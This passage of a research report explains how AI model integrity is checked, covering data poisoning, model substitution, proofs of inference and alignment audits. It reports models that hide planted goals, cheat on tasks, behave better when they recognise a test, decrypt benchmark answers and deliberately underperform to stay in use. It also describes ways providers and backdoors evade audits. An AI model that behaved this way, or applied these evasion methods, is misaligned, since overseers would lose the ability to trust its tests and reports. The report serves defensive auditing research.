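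Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of add-on weights, and it was strongest when the add-on was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a small Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

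This makes subliminal learning an unreliable tool for an attacker, but also means that a tester who uses a different prompt could miss the trait. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is somewhat stronger than its experiments support. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

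Banerjee and Aarne note that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. If developers keep a provenance record of which model generated each piece of synthetic data, an auditor can at least see where subliminal learning could occur.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe two attacks that are harder to find in the data. In Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from training examples that contain neither. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting either attack in a dataset. An auditor with the full dataset and a perfect proof of training could therefore still miss a planted behaviour.

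### The wider meaning of "AI integrity"

A model can be compromised before it has finished weights to sign, so Banerjee and Aarne extend integrity to all of training. They define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. The definition covers the weights, the training data, and the infrastructure for training and running the model.

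Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering can be harder to detect in an AI model than in ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so a security tool can flag a changed line. A model learns its behaviour from data, and poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the weights. The stakes are also rising, since 64% of US federal employees in one survey used AI daily or several times a week, and a single compromised coding model could put flaws into software across the economy. Yet companies and governments have paid less attention to integrity than to other parts of security. Companies work to prevent outages because outages cost them money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering.

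The words "secret or unauthorised" make this definition broader than an ordinary integrity check. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt would still have been a breach under the IAPS definition if an xAI executive had secretly approved it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives in particular, because they can often override security controls.

The report proposes four lines of defence:

- **Infrastructure security** restricts who can change the weights, data and filters, keeps tamper-proof logs, requires several people to approve a release, and compares running models with approved hashes.
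- **Data auditing** filters out poisoned material and records where the rest came from.
- **Model auditing** tests the finished model's behaviour and examines its internal workings.
- **AI control** monitors and restricts a model in use, on the assumption that the other defences may have failed.

Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped. Hashes and signatures can provide proof, filters and model audits provide evidence, and control limits the damage without showing whether the model is sound. A developer that claims to have protected its model's "integrity" in this wide sense may therefore be offering a mixture of proof, evidence and damage limitation.

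| Threat | Does the IAPS definition cover it? | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder swaps the finished weights | Yes | Hashes and signatures |
| An outsider plants poisoned text on public websites | Yes | Data filters, model audits, control |
| An employee poisons private training data | Yes | Access controls, logs, model audits, control |
| An executive secretly makes the model serve their own interests | Yes, because the change is secret | Approval by several people, model audits, control |
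| A misaligned AI tampers with the training of its successor | Yes, with the AI as the attacker | Access controls, logs, model audits, control |
| Approved training produces a goal that nobody intended | No | Model audits and control may still help |

The last two threats are closely related. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, alongside governments, insiders and terrorists. They say these systems developed their bad goals during training. If such a system sabotages the next model, that is an integrity failure, because the change was unauthorised. But if the developer trained the first system as planned and nobody interfered, the definition doesn't cover how that system got its goals.

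*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing it. If someone planted the loyalty deliberately, investigators may find a suspicious file, login or approval, but a goal that arises by accident leaves no such trail. Tests that look directly for bad goals could find either kind.

The sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was a fault of this kind, though no one planted it. A complete, signed and truthful training record would have listed the new reward signal as an approved change.

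## Checking which model gave an answer

A signature on a model's files is useful to someone who has the files, but most users never do. They send a prompt to a company's servers and get text back, and the company may store a correctly signed model while using a cheaper one to generate the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give two ordinary reasons for a swap: smaller or compressed models cost less to run, and a busy service may send requests to whichever model has spare capacity. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user.

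Asking a model what it is doesn't establish which model gave an answer. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's Llama, the models' answers about their identity became much less reliable.

A user can compare the service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. If the provider cooperates, the user can also get a signed report from the hardware or a mathematical proof that particular weights produced the answer.

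### What resellers and gateways deliver

Substitution seems to be common in at least one part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. Of 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences that used language models through an API, 21 had used at least one such reseller. The search eventually found 17 resellers, whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

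Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 endpoints, each offering one named model, from three popular resellers. They sent prompts that draw different answers from different models and compared the replies with a database of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through all three resellers.

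A failed match is evidence of substitution but not proof, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know what the operators intended. The damage to safety research is much the same either way. Some resellers' models scored as less harmful than the official one and others as nearly twice as harmful, so a researcher could publish a safety finding about the official model after testing a different one.

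Commercial gateways similar to OpenRouter did better, but not uniformly. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained software to identify which of 24 models gave an answer, using features such as correctness, number of reasoning steps and formatting. The software attributed 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service to GPT-5. Nine of the ten gateways studied offered GPT-5. The software attributed between 89% and 97% of the answers to GPT-5 at five of them, but 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% at the other four.

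The gateway at 13% probably wasn't sending most requests to GPT-5. But, as in the Gemini experiment, other parts of the served system could also explain the difference, so we can't tell from the figures what share of answers were swapped. Lin and colleagues found another clue in long conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o remembered early details much better than its smaller GPT-4o mini, but one gateway's versions of the two did almost equally badly, perhaps because the same model was behind both names.

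### Comparing answers with a known copy

For an open-weight model, a user can run the published weights and compare the results directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles.
2. Collect about ten answers to each from the service and ten from a trusted copy, using the same settings.
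3. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times, measuring the distance each time, to see how much of it chance can produce.
5. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, conclude that the service differs from the trusted copy.

The distance depends on how often answers agree. Suppose the trusted copy completes "The sky is" with "blue" 90% of the time and "clear" 10% of the time, while the service gives those words 60% and 40% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The squared distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the trusted copy and the service had the same probabilities. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions where two answers have the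 same token.

In simulations, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's reference weights. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, only one or two would be expected to differ by chance. These tests were run more than two years ago, and a difference could come from compression or a software bug as well as from another model. But some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a different language model would have.

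A determined provider can evade this test by recognising likely test questions and sending only those to the right model, or by using the substitute for only some requests. If the provider in the example used the substitute for a fifth of requests, the squared distance would fall to a twenty-fifth of its size, or 0.0072. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from Llama models and their 8-bit compressed copies, with 20% coming from the compressed copy, the test did no better than chance.

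Compressed copies are hard to spot even without mixing. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version, and the classifiers were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%. The same tests would also miss a substitute that misbehaves only on rare requests, so a small difference in results doesn't show that a swap is harmless.

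Much of a provider's room to cheat comes from randomness. A checker can't rerun a request and expect the same words, because the software picks tokens at random and different chips round numbers differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a Qwen model gave 80 different answers even with random token selection switched off.

The method fixes the random choice and allows for rounding differences. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a number from which software always generates the same sequence of "random" numbers. The checker then feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the checker calculates a total for every possible token, *ℓ* + *T* × *g*, where *ℓ* is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *g* is the shared random number. The provider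 should have sent the token with the highest total. If it sent another, the checker records the gap between the two totals. A gap of 0.01 is probably rounding, but a run of large gaps means the provider ran something else.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit compressed model from the original almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the checker used different chips. Honest companies can also use the method to look for bugs in their own services. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens.

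The checker needs the weights, so for a closed model only the developer or an auditor with access can run this check. The provider also mustn't choose the seed alone, or it could try many seeds until one gave the answer it wanted.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, the machine running the model produces signed evidence of what it loaded. The method relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Nvidia's recent AI chips support these environments, so a language model can run inside one.

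The processor hashes the software as the machine starts, and this hash is called a measurement. The weights load later, from a disk that the operator may control, so a basic measurement doesn't cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells AI hosting in such environments, closes the gap in three steps:

1. It splits the model's files into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes together until a single root hash remains. It publishes the root hash.
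2. It puts the root hash in the machine's start-up settings, which are part of the measurement.
3. Whenever the AI software reads a block from the disk, the operating system checks it against the root hash and returns an error if it doesn't match.

The user's software then sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing this number and the measurement, using a key that the chip maker has certified. The user's software checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurement with a published reference value. Without the fresh number, a provider could save a good report, change the software and then send the old report. The report should also cover the key for the user's encrypted connection. Otherwise a provider could pass on a genuine report from one machine while another machine wrote the answers.

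Attestation adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. Protection cut tokens per second by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service runs. In Tinfoil's own measurements, checking every block made a model take about 80% longer to load from a fast disk, but this happens when the server starts and doesn't slow down the answers.

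How much users can learn from a match depends on the reference value. Anyone can recompute the root hash of an open-weight model. Users of a closed model can confirm that the same weights answered them yesterday and today, but they need someone with access to confirm that these are the weights the developer described. A match also doesn't cover prompts and filters outside the measured software.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

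Cai and colleagues observe that attestation moves trust from the provider to the hardware maker. The user also has to trust the software inside the protected environment, whoever publishes the reference value, and anyone with physical access to the machine.

Since 2025, academic teams have shown how much that last condition matters. Using inexpensive equipment, they placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, then recorded or redirected the encrypted data passing between them. These processors always encrypted the same value at the same address to the same pattern, so the patterns revealed information about the data. Some attacks recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker sign a valid report for a machine that has no protection.

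The chip makers' main reply was that their products don't promise to stop an attacker who has physical access to the memory. This limited protection may be enough for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and is worried about remote hackers. It doesn't help a regulator who suspects the AI company, because the company may own the machines and so have that access. The regulator would need independent control over the building, or at least inspections and seals.

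The signatures may also be a weakness. Intel's standard reports use P-256, one of the elliptic curves that came into doubt in December 2026. If someone can break P-256, they could forge a report without a circuit board.

### Proofs of inference

Instead of relying on protected hardware, a provider can attach a cryptographic proof to an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. After answering a request, it generates a proof that those weights produce this output from this prompt. A company with a closed model would need a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the weights.

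The user could repeat the whole calculation, but that would take the weights and expensive chips. Proof systems use random checks instead. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider reports this product:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Reported product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 28 and 38, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 104 and 236. The reported product multiplied by 2 and 3 also gives 104 and 236, so it passes. If the provider had reported 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239 and the check would have failed. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and this check takes three million. A wrong product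 passes only if the random numbers cancel the errors, which is extremely unlikely when the numbers are drawn from a large enough range. Proofs of inference extend this principle to every step of the model, and let the user check the answer against the commitment without having the weights.

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called these proofs impractical for production, citing a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built one, FlashProve, with academic partners and the cryptography company StarkWare. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other, a rival from the company MoonMath.ai.

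| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Computing time compared with normal running | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 megabytes | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
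| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because each team measured against different serving software. Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's ratio in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and also reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve reaches 110 tokens a second by handling 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. It runs at about 17 tokens a second when handling one request at a time, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

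Constantin's headline slightly overstates the result. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, the most likely one to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard, and it still passes a reply that the provider has cut short. Solberg has a competing product, but an auditor can check this distinction in FlashProve's settings. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, and takes its seed from a number that the user supplies. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open-weight models for now.

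Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs every rounding step to be exact. FlashProve's version gave a different most likely token than the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. The proof applies only if the provider serves the whole-number version, and safety tests on the original model don't automatically carry over to that version.

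Users of a proof have to trust the mathematics, the program that checks the proof, and whoever connected the commitment to a named model. Both systems build their commitments from hash functions, so the December doubts about elliptic curves don't directly affect them. Anthropic's team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that FlashProve's protocol accepts only true statements if its cryptographic assumptions hold. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so an auditor still has to compare them.

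With this much overhead, few providers would prove every answer. But a provider can produce proofs afterwards, so an auditor could pick a random sample of answers that users have already received. Proving one request in a thousand with FlashProve would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If a provider had swapped models in 1% of requests, 300 random proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one swapped answer. The proofs would have to cover whole replies, because two models often produce the same next token.

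### Choosing a method

| Method | What a good result shows | Cost | Whom or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers | The sampled answers resemble the reference model's | Under $1 per test in 2024 | The reference copy, and the provider not to treat test questions differently |
| Replaying answers with a shared seed | The sampled answers are very close to what the reference model would have produced | Running a trusted copy on the sampled answers | Whoever runs the copy and decides how large a gap to allow |
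| Remote attestation | A protected machine loaded the measured software and weights | Under 3% fewer tokens per second on a busy server in one test | The chip maker, the software, the reference value and the machine's physical security |
| Proof of inference | The committed weights produce the tokens that the proof covers | 41 to 94 times normal computing time | The cryptography, the checking program and the published commitment |

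A customer who wants to know whether a cheap host compresses an open model can start by comparing answers. A regulator who suspects a developer of secretly swapping models needs a method that works even if the developer tries to cheat. The current options are attestation on machines the developer can't tamper with, or proofs for a random sample of requests if the model and its requests are small enough.

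Even a perfect result shows only which model gave the answer. If the developer had published the hash of one of the poisoned models that Souly and colleagues trained, that model would pass every check in the table, even when it answered with gibberish.

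## Testing what the model is trying to do

An auditor who has confirmed which model is answering still has to find out what that model is trying to do. In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so they rely on indirect evidence.

### Four kinds of evidence about goals

Suppose a coding model passes every test its developer sets. Its goal may be to write good code or to get high scores, and as long as the scoring is sound, both goals produce the same behaviour. An auditor can tell them apart by setting a task whose scoring has a loophole, but this works only for goals the auditor has thought of. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

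Auditors who have the weights can also study a model's internal activity. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into many features, which researchers label according to the text that activates them. These labels are interpretations, so a feature labeled "deception" might be active when the model deceives someone or when it processes a crime novel.

Training history tells an auditor which behaviour the developer rewarded, but not what the model learned from it, as the GPT-4o update showed.

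Researchers can also test auditing methods by planting a goal in a model, training the model to hide it, and seeing whether auditors find it. If the auditors succeed, their methods can find that kind of goal in that kind of model, but the next model they examine may have a different kind of goal.

Developers combine these kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview considers experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and the model's ability to keep secrets. That ability matters because a model that can't keep a secret would have trouble hiding a goal.

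### Four teams and one planted goal

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately gave a model a goal that ordinary training might produce by accident. The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even where those scores were wrong. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the reward model's supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began exploiting others that it had seen only in the documents. Finally, they trained it to conceal the goal.

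Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The experiment used one model and one restricted team, so it can't show how much of the difference came from access and how much from the people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) cite another audit in which prompting alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. They also point out that human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so they built a larger test with an AI model as the auditor.

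### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, some versions were trained on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour.

At first, many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. The milder method trained a model to copy answers that another model had edited to remove the confession. The harsher method, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

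The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
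|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the user's role, with similar help | 53.2% |
| Answers with forced opening words, with similar help | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers from a copy of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues a piece of raw text without the chat format, and may reveal something it has learned to hide as an assistant. An outside auditor with only a chat window couldn't use this method.

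The 58.0% is an average over very different results. Text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. Those models had been trained to write documents about their own hidden behaviour, so it isn't surprising that they reproduced some of this material when completing text. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the harsher training, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

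Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of the teams that had full access in 2025, because those teams also had the training data, and Haiku often made poor use of what its tools found. In one case, the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, a strong clue to the hidden behaviour, which was faking solutions to coding tests. Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. The honesty tool made auditing worse, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

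### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even by violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. It appeared in at most 1 in 100 similar conversations about a different politician, and in at most 1 in 40 conversations about the intended politician but without the extreme views. An auditor asking ordinary questions would have almost no chance of finding it.

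Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors increasing amounts of information:

| What the auditor knew | Result of five fixed prompting methods |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and the situation that triggers this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

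The zeros cover 3,150 answers from seven trained models. Petri, which holds its own conversations with a model, did no better without the name.

Auditors still had trouble when they were told both the politician's name and the trigger. With that information, Petri brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the same conversations before any loyalty training. To tell whether a model was loyal, an auditor would therefore have to compare its results with those for other politicians and for a model without the loyalty training. Checking 100 politicians against 50 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations.

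The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples from each mixture for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples rated most worrying were poisoned; at 3.125%, one of three was. These counts are small, but finding one poisoned sample is enough to start an investigation.

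Such a small sample would be useless for detecting the far more diluted poison that Souly and colleagues tested. But a loyalty may be harder to hide in the data than a simple backdoor. Under the same training setup, a fixed phrase and response took fewer than 900 examples to install, whereas the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000. Lamerton and Roger warn that attacks such as Phantom Transfer might evade this check altogether. They didn't test methods that examine a model's internal activity, which have caught some simpler backdoors, so their result shows only that the loyalty evades black-box audits.

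### What a clean audit shows

How far should a clean audit reduce someone's suspicion? That depends on how likely a hidden goal was beforehand and how often the audit would have found one. If *p* is the earlier probability and *d* is the audit's detection rate, and the audit never accuses a clean model, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

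Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 out of 10,000 models (10%) have a hidden goal. An audit that catches 58.0% of them would miss 420. It would also pass the 9,000 clean models, so 420 of its 9,420 clean results, or about 4.5%, would be wrong.

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Hidden goals missed | Clean results | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
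| 58.0% | AuditBench, best tool | 420 | 9,420 | 4.5% |
| 35.5% | AuditBench, ordinary chat | 645 | 9,645 | 6.7% |
| 22.2% | AuditBench, hardest models | 778 | 9,778 | 8.0% |
| 0% | Fixed prompts without the politician's name | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

The best tool cuts the risk by somewhat more than half, and ordinary chat cuts it by a third. To lower the risk from 10% to 1%, an audit would have to catch about 91% of hidden goals. Two audits that each caught 58% would leave a risk of 1.9% if their misses were independent, but audits with similar methods will probably miss the same models.

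The probability assigned before the audit matters at least as much. If it was 50%, a clean audit with the best tool lowers it only to 30%. Nobody knows the right starting probability for a frontier model, and people who disagree about it will still disagree after the audit.

False alarms also matter. If the audit with a 58% detection rate also flagged one clean model in five, a model that passed would have a 5.5% chance of not being clean, which isn't much worse than with no false alarms. But only about a quarter of the models it flagged would actually have a problem.

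The AuditBench rates illustrate the calculation, but they aren't detection rates for real audits. Every one of the 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the auditor was right to assume there was something to find, and the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. The auditor had ten guesses, and the judge knew the answer. Several of the behaviours, such as becoming ever more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are hardly goals. Sheshadri and colleagues say the brief extra training used to plant the behaviours may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops throughout training. These differences suggest that real audits would do worse. But Haiku was a modest auditor with a small budget, and a developer can use a stronger model for much longer, with access to the training records.

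### Models that recognise the test

Using a detection rate measured on planted goals also requires assuming that the model behaves under audit as it would in use, but models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of the model's ability to find obscure information on the web. In some cases, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

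A model may behave better in an alignment audit because it has recognised the test. An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that this can happen. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

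This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated very little across a set of obvious traps, then exploited a real flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, so its low score on the traps was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

To measure test recognition, Anthropic has an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during each audit conversation. A judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports from the latest system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 was judged to have done this in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how recognizing the test changed the model's choices. Without that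 estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might continue despite a warning it should have heeded. peralice's added sentence named roughly what the test measured, which may be why it had such an effect.

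Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test give stronger evidence than comparisons. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. It also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, so at least part of its good conduct had depended on recognising the test.

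*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside tester declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model recognised its tests so often. In Apollo Research's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, described in *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to stay in use, so a model that recognises a test doesn't always behave well.

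One response is to make tests out of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. The model then sees few of the clues that give away an artificial test, and the sample reflects what people ask. Outsiders don't have those private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on about 100,000 public ones, with five models and 19 categories of bad behaviour. It compared the results with its estimates from real use. The method suits common faults such as sycophancy, but it would probably miss a loyalty to one politician, because few past conversations would trigger it.

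*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and monitoring methods from models' training text. So far, the proposal is supported by argument rather than experiments. Developers could also train models not to mention that they have noticed a test, but Hobbhahn warns that this may only make it harder to see when they have noticed one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, want researchers to study models' reasoning about tests now, while current models still make that possible.

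### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests and full access to the weights would still leave one gap, which *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved mathematically. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model to approve loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

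The first method uses digital signatures. The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model works normally. Without the secret key, finding an application that triggers the backdoor means forging a signature, so a tester could send billions of applications and never see anything wrong. Someone reading the model's code might notice the signature check, but still couldn't trigger it without the key.

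The second method withstands inspection of the whole model. It applies to a simple kind of network that multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, takes the cosine of each result, and adds the cosines up using trained weights. A positive total means approval. The company draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, so that adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the weighted terms for a loan application are −0.5, 0.4 and −0.9, the total is −1.0 and the model refuses the loan. Adding the key changes the terms to about 0.5, −0.4 and 0.9, so the total becomes positive and the model approves the loan.

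To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish the special numbers from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient method for this would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of post-quantum cryptography depends on those problems being hard.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
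|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories | Networks with one hidden layer, built on fixed random features |
| What the auditor can have | Unlimited use of the model | The complete model and its training data |
| What no efficient auditor can do | Find an input on which the altered model differs from the original | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
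| Assumption | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | No efficient method solves the relevant lattice problems in every case |

"Efficient" means the auditor's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An auditor with unlimited computing time could find either backdoor.

The second result also weakens proofs of honest training. The company can run the agreed program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a proof that covered just the program and the data would still pass. The client would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that they were genuine.

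The theorem about full access doesn't cover today's language models, which have many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of the second kind could survive such training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence training only by labelling examples, marking some inputs as triggers and others as normal. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those labels, so can a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

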